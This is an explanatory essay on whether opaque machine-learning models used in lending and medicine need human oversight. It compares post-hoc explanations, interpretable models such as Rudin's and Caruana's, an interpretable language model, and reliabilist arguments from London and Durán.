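# Do AI decisions that cannot be explained need a human in the loop?

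## What opacity, explanation and human oversight mean

Banks, hospitals, insurers and employers use machine-learning models to assess how likely a borrower is to default, whether a scan shows a tumour, or how well a candidate would do in a job. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its rules from past examples instead of from a programmer. Many of the accurate ones are opaque, meaning that engineers can record every operation the program performs and still be unable to explain why it gave one output rather than another. Philosophers, regulators and computer scientists disagree about whether an opaque model should make serious decisions on its own, and whether having a person check its outputs makes up for the missing explanation.

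Suppose a woman with an income of £30,000 asks her bank for a loan. The bank's model uses her account history to estimate a 15 percent risk that she will fall badly behind on payments. The bank lends only when that risk is below 10 percent, so it refuses her. In tests, the model has separated good borrowers from bad ones better than anything else the bank has tried. But when she asks why her risk was put at 15 percent, neither the loan officer nor the engineers who built the model know.

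The applicant is invented, but banks do use models like this. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, which the digital bank Nubank uses for credit decisions on more than 100 million customers. Its main part is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, with 330 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The transformer processes a customer's transactions in sequence, much as a chatbot processes words, and a second network adds 291 prepared facts such as credit-bureau scores. Together they estimate whether the customer will be 65 days late on a payment in six months' time.

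Nubank's earlier model used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes this method as often the strongest machine-learning benchmark in credit risk, while simpler linear and logistic models remain the reference for regulators. nuFormer raised the AUC by 1.25 percent, in relative terms, over the boosted trees. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who pays. Braithwaite and colleagues estimate that the improvement is three times what usually makes a new model worthwhile.

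### Opacity, secrecy and lack of expertise

A refused applicant may get no explanation because the company keeps its model private, whether or not the model's decisions can be explained. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned down a German woman after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score, which Verfassungsblog (2023) gives as 85.96, and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights.

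SCHUFA says it uses logistic regression and gradient tree boosting. Logistic regression multiplies each fact about a person by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Anyone who has the weights can redo the calculation and see what lowered the score. As Blasek (2025) told a German conference, people learned the name of the method but not which facts counted or how much weight each carried. Disclosing the weights would have solved this problem.

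If the bank sent the woman with the £30,000 income all the parameters of its network, she would know no more than before. The CJEU made a similar point in a later dispute, which arose after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

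Lack of expertise is a separate obstacle to understanding a decision. SCHUFA has since introduced a new score, from 100 to 999 points, that a customer can add up by hand from twelve criteria. A person with no payment disruptions on file gets 264 points for that criterion, according to PwC Legal. The new score is an interpretable model, one simple or structured enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Customers were still puzzled. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), reviewed advice-centre cases from March to May 2026 and found people reporting that their scores had dropped at the changeover, sometimes markedly, without any change in their behaviour. An adviser who knows the points table can find which criterion lowered a customer's score. A neural network has no such table, so even its developers cannot trace a drop in this way.

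Interpretability comes in degrees, even within one family of models. A decision tree with three questions about a borrower is interpretable, but in practice nobody could follow one with three thousand. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, cites research that puts the limit of what people can follow at about seven rules.

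### Why a network is opaque when every number in it is open

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity for computer simulations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts his worry that a simulation runs through more steps than anyone can inspect and verify. He later tied the definition to a particular knower at a particular time. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes the strict form, in which a process is opaque to a person who, because of the kind of being they are, cannot know everything in it that matters to the result. A model's opacity therefore depends on who is trying to understand it and what tools they have.

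A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result. Training starts with arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on past cases, so no engineer picks them. The bank can open the file that stores the final weights, which is why *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that these networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls that sense numerically trivial.

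In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman (2026) gives two reasons why the open file does not help. First, there are too many operations to survey. Reading out nuFormer's weights at one a second would take more than ten years, and the network performs hundreds of billions of multiplications to score one customer with a long transaction history. Second, the operations are sub-symbolic, so no single one means anything to a person. When the program multiplies 0.83 by −0.21, for example, neither number is the applicant's income or overdraft. Whatever the network has learned about income is spread over many weights, which also serve other purposes.

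Tree-based models are opaque only because they involve so many steps. Each branch in a boosted tree tests a condition that a loan officer would understand, such as whether income is below £32,000, but nobody can keep several hundred trees in mind at once. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* says that a person can understand the parts of a random forest, a related method, even when they cannot understand the whole. In a neural network, the individual parts are unreadable as well.

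Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that the history of training cannot be relied on to supply the missing reason, even though developers can log every adjustment to every weight. They separate prediction opacity (nobody knows what patterns the finished network uses) from learning opacity (nobody fully understands how the weights came to be what they are), and they trace learning opacity to features that training shares with complex systems in nature. A small difference in the starting weights can grow into a quite different network, each adjustment depends on the weights left by earlier ones, and the outcome is sensitive to the training data. Networks would not learn as they do without these features, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Their argument is a conceptual one about how networks come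 about, and it leaves open how much researchers might learn by examining the inside of a finished network.

### Two explanations of the same refusal

The bank can still give its applicant a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it. Usage is not settled, and they note that the US standards agency NIST reverses the two meanings.

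One common method, additive feature attribution, divides the difference between this applicant's risk and the average applicant's into a share for each fact about her. Its best-known version is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players. Suppose the woman differs from other applicants in two ways, her income and her three recent overdrafts. The method runs the model with one or both facts hidden, by replacing them with values from other applicants and averaging the outputs.

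| Facts about her that the model receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6% |
| Income only | 8% |
| Overdrafts only | 10% |
| Both | 15% |

If the method reveals her income first, income adds 2 points (from 6 to 8). If it reveals income after the overdrafts, income adds 5 (from 10 to 15). SHAP takes the average over both orders, 3.5 points. The overdrafts add 4 points when they come first and 7 when they come second, so their share is 5.5. The shares then add up exactly:

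15 = 6 + 3.5 + 5.5

The prediction for a person equals the average prediction plus the sum of the contributions of that person's facts. With 291 facts there are far too many orders to run, so the software estimates the averages from a sample of orders.

The bank's letter would also leave out the effect of combining the two facts. Alone, income adds 2 points and overdrafts add 4, but together they add 9. The extra 3 points arise because this model counts overdrafts more heavily against someone with a low income. SHAP divides those 3 points equally between the two facts, so a reader who sees only "income 3.5, overdrafts 5.5" cannot tell that the combination mattered.

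A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For a refused loan applicant, the method alters her data and reruns the model to find the smallest change that would have led to an offer. In an example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. She can understand that without any statistics. But the same model might also have accepted her at £30,000 if she had no overdrafts, in which case both counterfactuals are true and the bank chooses which one to send. Neither shows whether the model was right to treat her income as it did.

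Both methods work from outside the model, by changing inputs and watching outputs. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and so helps predict what the model does in similar cases. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but unfaithful, that a small change in the data can yield a drastically different explanation, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. Buijsman reads most experiments so far as showing that such explanations improve people's decisions little or not at all.

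### Where the human stands

Many proposals rely on a person to supply what the model lacks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately working to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, by monitoring the system and intervening when needed. It measures the effectiveness of oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. By that measure, having a person sign every refusal letter is effective only if it prevents some wrong refusals.

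People can be more or less closely involved in individual decisions. With a human in the loop, a loan officer must make or approve each decision, such as the refusal of the woman's loan, before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system issues decisions while an officer watches and can halt or reverse them. At a greater distance, managers set the goal and the 10 percent cut-off but never look at individual cases. They review totals, such as how many borrowers defaulted this quarter or whether one group is refused more often than another. Gaube and colleagues call work on single outputs real-time oversight, and work on aggregates, which leads to retraining or redesign, systemic oversight. They add a compliance layer for people who enforce rules and contracts.

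The number of decisions alone can determine which of these forms of oversight are possible. Nubank runs nuFormer on all its customers once a day, which takes about five hours. The bank would need more than 200,000 reviewers working eight-hour days to spend one minute on each of 100 million scores. It could have people review some cases, such as refusals of large loans. Braithwaite and colleagues describe aggregate monitoring, which automatically compares recent data with data from the training period.

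The demands on the overseer vary too. Gaube and colleagues list handover, where a person takes over when the system fails; error detection, where the person spots a bad output and overrides it; and synergy, where person and system together do better than either alone. Synergy requires appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People often fail to do this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. For example, a loan officer who has approved two hundred sensible refusals in a row may not notice that the next one is a mistake.

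### The argument for keeping a human in the loop

With these terms the case against letting an opaque model decide on its own comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. No one can foresee or diagnose the errors of an opaque model.
2. High-stakes decisions need someone to catch errors and to give reasons.
3. A trained human can do both.
4. So an opaque model may advise on a high-stakes decision, but it may not make it.

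Buijsman illustrates the first premise with Tesla's driving software, which misclassified the full moon as an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. Nobody had predicted this error, and developers generally find such mistakes only through extensive testing. It was easy to understand afterwards, because the moon is round and yellowish, so "no one can diagnose" is too strong as a general claim. Buijsman replies that most errors are subtler. If the bank's network had relied on a coincidental pattern in the woman's transaction history, neither she nor the bank would have an obvious place to look for the cause.

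The first premise is in some tension with the third. If the engineers cannot tell when the model has gone wrong, it is unclear how a loan officer who knows less about it would. The officer has to bring something else, such as a payslip the model never received or an independent judgment of the whole application. Much of the dispute depends on whether reviewers in fact do this, which is an empirical question.

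People who would allow only interpretable models in high-stakes decisions accept the first two premises but deny the third, because a reviewer who cannot follow the model will struggle to correct it. Those who think tested reliability is enough deny that a high-stakes decision needs reasons, and they respond to the worry about unforeseen errors by citing measurements of how often the model errs. Those who think people are owed reasons treat the second premise as the important one, and they accept the third only where the human's stated reasons decided the case. Defenders of the trained human overseer accept all three premises and conclude that a loan officer should make the final decision on the woman's application.

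## The case for using only interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

The bank could use an interpretable model instead of having to explain an opaque one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where she discusses courts and hospitals as well as lenders. She thinks post-hoc explanations are unreliable. She also thinks that on structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as income or age, developers can usually build an interpretable model about as accurate as an opaque one. So in her view, anyone deploying an opaque model should first have to show that no interpretable model would do as well.

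### When an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time

Rudin mostly uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the outputs of the opaque one. If the imitation matched the original for every possible loan applicant, a bank could discard the original and use the imitation to make its lending decisions. Otherwise, the imitation gets the original's output wrong for some applicants. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, and she gives the example of one that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time.

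Suppose the bank's network has decided 1,000 applications. An analyst finds a simple rule that approximates its decisions: refuse anyone with three or more overdrafts in the past year. The rule gives the same decision as the network for 900 of the applicants.

| | Rule: refuse | Rule: lend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network refuses | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Network lends | 50 | 750 | 800 |

Most of that agreement comes from people who got their loans. The people who want an explanation are the 200 whom the network refused, and the rule is wrong about 50 of them. One of the 50 might be a man with no overdrafts. A letter blaming overdrafts for his refusal would be false, and since he would have got his loan under the rule, the rule can't show him what to change.

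The bank can find these 50 people by running the rule and the network side by side. That comparison can't provide the same check for the 150 people both would refuse, because two models can reach the same output for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that includes race can imitate one that never uses it. Rudin thinks it is entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations.

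*In bias we trust?* (Zewe, 2022) reports research finding that explanation methods can also be less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies less clearly to SHAP, whose shares add up to the network's actual output for one applicant, and to counterfactuals, which can be true. Rudin objects that such methods leave too much out. For example, a saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. She shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. She also worries that a bank may send an applicant the less useful counterfactual, because it does not know whether the applicant would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job. A better method might reduce these practical failings.

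### Why a model learned that asthma protects against pneumonia

A case from the 1990s shows what a readable model can reveal. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US project in which researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models they trained were neural networks, one of which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

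The researchers also trained a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, but doctors knew it would be dangerous to use it to decide whom to admit. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The model had learned the risk for asthmatics who get intensive care, but the hospital would have used it to decide which patients didn't need that care.

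Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, because those asthmatics had also received intensive care. A model that rated them low-risk would have scored better on the test.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without the asthma column, but they could not know what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home. So the team chose logistic regression. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

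Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more flexible readable model. It adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each *f* is a curve a doctor can see on a graph, and the few terms that combine two facts appear as heat maps. A final formula converts the total into a probability. The asthma pattern appeared again, and a doctor could delete or redraw that term. The graphs also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk, probably for similar reasons. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana says the old network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower risk.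 Nobody had noticed, because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

This is good evidence for Rudin's view, because the separate readable system had revealed one bad pattern to the researchers but not others. But the graphs did not show which patterns were bad. Doctors recognised the asthma term as bad because they already knew about asthma. The same model shows a jump in risk at about age 86, which might reflect how doctors treat the very old or might be an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues could not tell which, and they warn against reading any of the curves as cause and effect.

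A post-hoc explanation can sometimes expose this kind of error too. Rudin mentions a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. She grants that even an explanation of an opaque model would have revealed this. An unreliable explanation may still be useful to a developer looking for faults, who can check each suspicion, but be a poor basis for a letter to one applicant.

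### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

In the 2015 comparison, the readable model had the highest AUC on the pneumonia data, at 0.857, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for random forests. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it was almost level with boosted trees (0.7833 against 0.7835). The readmission model had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to keep in mind, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms for each patient and showed the top six.

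Rudin reports similar results elsewhere. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake. A program called CORELS produced a model from Florida data with about the same rates of correct and false alarms as COMPAS, and it fits in a sentence: predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

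share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of length. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. A judge can see at once that this list takes no account of how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores that too, according to Rudin, and many judges may not know it.

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build an opaque model to predict loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between interpretable and opaque models on FICO's data.

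Rudin expects such results because of what she calls the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that do nearly as well as the best one on a given dataset. Data are limited, so many quite different models can be nearly tied, and a large and varied collection probably includes a simple one. Rudin offers this as a reason to look for a simple model, but it does not prove that one exists.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyzed in theory when requiring interpretability should reduce accuracy. They treat the requirement as restricting the developer to a subset of the available models. A model's error then has two parts. The first is the error of the best model in the permitted set, which the restriction may increase but cannot reduce. The second is the extra error from failing to find that best model with limited data, which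 can shrink when there are fewer models to choose from.

Suppose the best possible opaque model would misjudge 8 percent of borrowers and the best possible readable one 9 percent. With only 2,000 past loans to train on, the opaque model's error rate might be 4 points above its best and the readable model's 1 point above, so the readable model would make fewer errors, 10 percent against 12. With millions of loans, both gaps shrink towards zero, and the opaque model's error rate is about 1 point lower. So small hospitals may lose no accuracy under Rudin's policy, while a bank with 100 million customers loses some.

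Comparisons on real datasets are also mixed. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, trained seven types of model on two public datasets, one on 1,044 Portuguese school students and one on 21,613 house sales near Seattle. On both, the best opaque and best interpretable models were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy. The researchers also tested the housing models in a way closer to how an agency would use them, assuming that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses and wanted to find expensive ones. Of the houses the best opaque model flagged for inspection, 85 percent were expensive, compared with 78 percent for the best interpretable model. On the same measure, the two kinds tied at 77 percent on the school data, although a flaw in the records had made that task easier for every model. Participants in the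 study also understood the interpretable models no better than the opaque ones.

The acceptable loss in predictive performance depends on the business. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 drug-research tasks, where the best opaque method beat the main readable one by an average of less than 5 percent in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. The paper calls this gap modest. Nubank considered nuFormer's small gain in AUC well worth having, but that gain was measured against boosted trees, so it does not show how much performance the bank would have lost by using a readable model.

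Rudin's proposals for regulators allow for cases like these. Under the stricter one, nobody could deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The housing result shows a problem with the stricter rule, because whether a company complied could depend on which performance measure the regulator chose. The weaker rule would at least make the accuracy figures public, and those who put accuracy first would then choose the more accurate model, interpretable or not.

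### Images and language

Rudin accepts that opaque networks have large advantages on images and that interpretability is harder to define there. Unlike a column headed "income", a single pixel has no meaning on its own, so a short list of pixels would explain nothing. She proposes building readable steps into the network. One network she helped design identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These comparisons are the calculation that produces the answer, and networks of this kind were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a person who sees two matched patches may not know whether they matched on colour, shape or lighting.

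Language was an even harder case until developers tried a similar approach at scale. In August 2026 a team at Guide Labs published *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model the team built itself.

An ordinary language model converts text into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A final layer then turns the hidden state into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Steerling-8B has an extra step just before the final layer, which rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

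hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 topics, tones and other attributes that people have names for. To make the library, the team had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text. For each concept, Steerling calculates a strength between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by that concept's list of numbers. The unknown concepts work the same way but have no labels, and they develop during training to capture what the known ones miss. The residual is whatever is left over. Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, any token's score is exactly the sum of a contribution from each concept and one from the residual.

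Steerling is also trained to fill in masked tokens, so text is missing from its inputs throughout training. This helps with a weakness of methods that blank out part of the input to see how the output changes. An ordinary model may never have been trained on blanks, so its response to one may reveal little about the word that was removed.

### How far Steerling-8B lags, and what its fits predict

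On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10 percent of open models of similar size on standard benchmarks. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, so the gap combines the effect of the concept step with the effect of less computing power. The comparison also leaves out the much larger models that companies use for their hardest tasks.

To isolate the concept step, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They did this for the usual kind of language model, which predicts the next token, and for Steerling's kind. They fitted the results to a standard formula,

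loss = *L* + *A*/*P*^α + *B*/*D*^β

in which loss measures prediction error, *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other quantities come from the fit. In both families Madsen and colleagues found a small, fixed shift in how fast loss falls with computing power, and no penalty that grows with scale. Loss in fact fell faster in the models with concepts, but they put this down to the smallest models starting at a disadvantage. The concept step takes up 89 percent of the parameters in a model of 10 million and only about 4 percent in Steerling-8B.

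They fitted similar curves to four measures of interpretability, and all four improved with computing power. These fits were looser, with computing power accounting for 49 to 75 percent of the variation between models. The table compares forecasts based on the small models with the team's measurements of Steerling-8B.

| Measure | Better when | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (loss) | lower | 2.61 | 2.72 |
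| Error in detecting labelled concepts | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between known and unknown concepts | lower | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Share of a token's score that comes from concepts | higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Fit between a concept's name and its top tokens (1 to 5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The forecasts were close enough that the approach looks workable at this size, though Steerling-8B did slightly worse than forecast on prediction error, on the share of the score that comes from concepts, and on how well the concepts' names fit, as judged by another language model. The concept share of 0.876 also includes unknown concepts, which have no names. If the token "refuse" got 3.0 points from known concepts, 2.2 from unknown ones and 0.8 from the residual, concepts would account for 87 percent of its score, but named concepts for only half.

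### Does a readable concept layer explain a whole decision?

Suppose the bank gave the woman's application to a model like this, and a known concept called "financial hardship" raised the score for "refuse" the most. The loan officer would know that this concept had the most influence, but not why the model found so much financial hardship in the application, because that happens earlier, in the transformer, which holds most of the parameters. The team can rank the words in the application by their influence on the output, but a ranking does not show how the transformer combined them. A doctor using the pneumonia model could follow the whole path from "has asthma" to a lower risk, while the loan officer could follow only the last step. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

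The concepts' names can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's contribution would be reported correctly, but a reviewer checking for sex discrimination would see only "sports". The training penalties meant to keep concepts close to their labels make this leakage less likely but don't rule it out.

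### What result would settle the matter

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out that accuracy and interpretability conflict only when no interpretable model is among the most accurate ones. Finding one accurate, interpretable model is therefore enough to show that they don't conflict for a particular task. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that they do, because such a model can exist and still be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a problem where a short logical formula fits the data perfectly, yet under a standard assumption in computer science no efficient method can always find one, while a longer and less readable formula is easy to learn. This is a good reason to put the burden of searching on the company that wants to use the opaque model, since otherwise nobody has much incentive to search.

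For lending, a fair test would give two teams the same data, time and budget, but restrict one team to readable models. The bank would compare their models on later borrowers, using the measure that matters to its decision. If the models did equally well, the bank would have no reason to use the opaque one for that task. If the opaque model still did better after a serious search for a readable alternative, even Rudin's stricter rule would allow it, and the bank would know how many more wrong decisions the readable model would make. Such a test is harder for hospitals to run, because they would need to know what happens to asthmatics who do not get intensive care, and withholding it to find out would be unethical.

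Testing Rudin's argument on language models would require a different experiment. Developers could plant a false pattern, like the asthma rule, in a body of text and train two large models on it with the same computing power, one with a concept layer and one without. Reviewers who saw only the named concepts would then try to find the pattern and switch it off. If they succeeded, and the model with concepts was about as accurate as the other, Rudin's argument would extend to text. If the pattern remained in the unknown concepts or the residual, the bank would again have an explanation that is right about most applicants and wrong about some, without knowing which.

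## The case that tested reliability is enough

Suppose the bank fairly compares readable and opaque models, and an opaque one makes fewer mistakes. Several philosophers think the bank should then use it, even if no one can explain its decisions. They argue that a model that makes fewer mistakes harms fewer people, and that people already rely on many things they can't explain.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

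The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) quotes his main examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and the reason it works is still uncertain.

London adds that plausible explanations have sometimes hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. He concludes that doctors should judge a diagnostic model as they judge a drug, by its results. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't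 need.

Under his proposal, hospitals should use a model only for the task on which researchers have tested it. The tests should include data from varied settings and a trial that compares patients' outcomes with those under ordinary care.

London can use these conditions to answer the case of the asthma patients. In his view, the pneumonia model correctly predicted their risk under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely go home. But somebody has to notice that these are different questions, and Caruana's team noticed by reading the rules. A trial might also have revealed the problem, but it would have involved sending some asthmatic patients home.

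Buijsman objects that a drug is a treatment, whereas a diagnosis is a decision. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, for example because it helped patients with similar symptoms. The bank can likewise say it uses its network because the network ranked past borrowers well, but that doesn't explain why this woman's risk came out at 15 percent and not 5. London could reply that the doctor is not much better off, because she can't know from a trial whether lithium will help the patient in front of her.

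### What counts as reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a theory called computational reliabilism. It builds on an older idea in the philosophy of knowledge, that people are justified in a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if they don't know how the process works. For example, people could trust their eyesight long before anyone understood the retina. Durán and Jongsma argue that if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

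Reliability here means more than a good test score. Durán and Jongsma start from four indicators that Durán and a colleague had proposed for computer simulations:

- developers have checked the program's results against known solutions and experimental data;
- researchers have checked that the results don't depend on some arbitrary feature of the model;
- similar methods have a record of success;
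- experts in the subject have assessed the program.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, shows why a high test score alone is not enough to establish reliability. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using more than 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that the original result was not just overfitting. Durán still considers the network unreliable because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing experts know about crime supports inferring criminality from facial features such as the distance between the eyes.

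So a reliabilist doesn't have to accept every model with a high score. But the example also shows that we still sometimes need to know what a model relies on. Anyone can see what is wrong with the face classifier, because a face is all it receives. The bank's network receives a long history of transactions, most of them reasonable evidence about a borrower, and an expert needs some way of finding a bad pattern before objecting to it. Durán also doesn't set a threshold for sufficient reliability. He says that indicators come in degrees and depend on context, and he leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict.

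The indicators can at least show that a program is dangerous without an explanation of any single output. Durán cites Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested it enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from harming a patient. An inspector could have found these problems without knowing how the machine arrived at a particular dose.

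Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could do the same job. A heatmap may look convincing, but the user needs some reason to believe that it reflects how the network works. If that reason is another explanation, the user needs a reason to believe that one too. Buijsman replies that some methods avoid this regress. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual explanation by changing the input as it describes and running the model again. The explanation leaves most of the model opaque, but there is no doubt that what it does say is correct.

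Durán and Jongsma want a doctor to decide what to do even when an algorithm is reliable, because doctors who believe the same prediction and want to put safety first can still choose different treatments. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby, one doctor might give antibiotics at once while another waits for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma don't think the doctor needs to understand the algorithm any more than she understands every detail of an MRI scanner.

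Anyone who thinks tested reliability is enough for a model to decide alone has to defend a stronger claim than this. That claim is easier to defend for the bank, whose managers made the value judgment in advance when they set the cut-off at 10 percent.

### Looking for bias from the outside

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as grounds for trusting a model or assurance that it doesn't discriminate, and mistake one possible means for the goal. She also thinks the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Pedeferri's 2021 summary of her paper, also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with someone who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. The description could be true and complete without giving any reason for the answer.

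Krishnan also appeals to reliabilism on the question of trust. To check for discrimination, she would look at the model's outcomes and training data. Suppose the bank lends to 2,000 men and 2,000 women whose predicted risk is 8 percent. If the predictions are right, about 160 in each group should default. If 160 men but only 100 women do, the model is overstating women's risk, and the bank can tell without looking inside the network.

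A check like this finds only the differences that somebody thought to look for. A model could treat men and women alike and still be unfair to recent immigrants with two jobs. Buijsman says more generally that outcome measures may not catch every problem in practice. Krishnan doesn't rule out interpretability here, and calls it "one tool among many".

Krishnan's third topic is how to combine a model's output with other evidence. If a doctor and a model reach the same diagnosis from different signs, their agreement counts for more than if both relied on the same blood test. She thinks people can find out which signs a model uses by testing it, without following its calculation. Buijsman agrees that this helps, but he doesn't think it is enough when the doctor and the model use the same signs and reach different diagnoses. Two doctors in that position would ask each other for their reasons.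 Software can flag a patient who is unlike those in the training data, but it can't show whether the model has handled the case sensibly.

### Are human reasons any clearer?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque too. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how well humans can explain themselves. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, states their argument in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that it should be more transparent.

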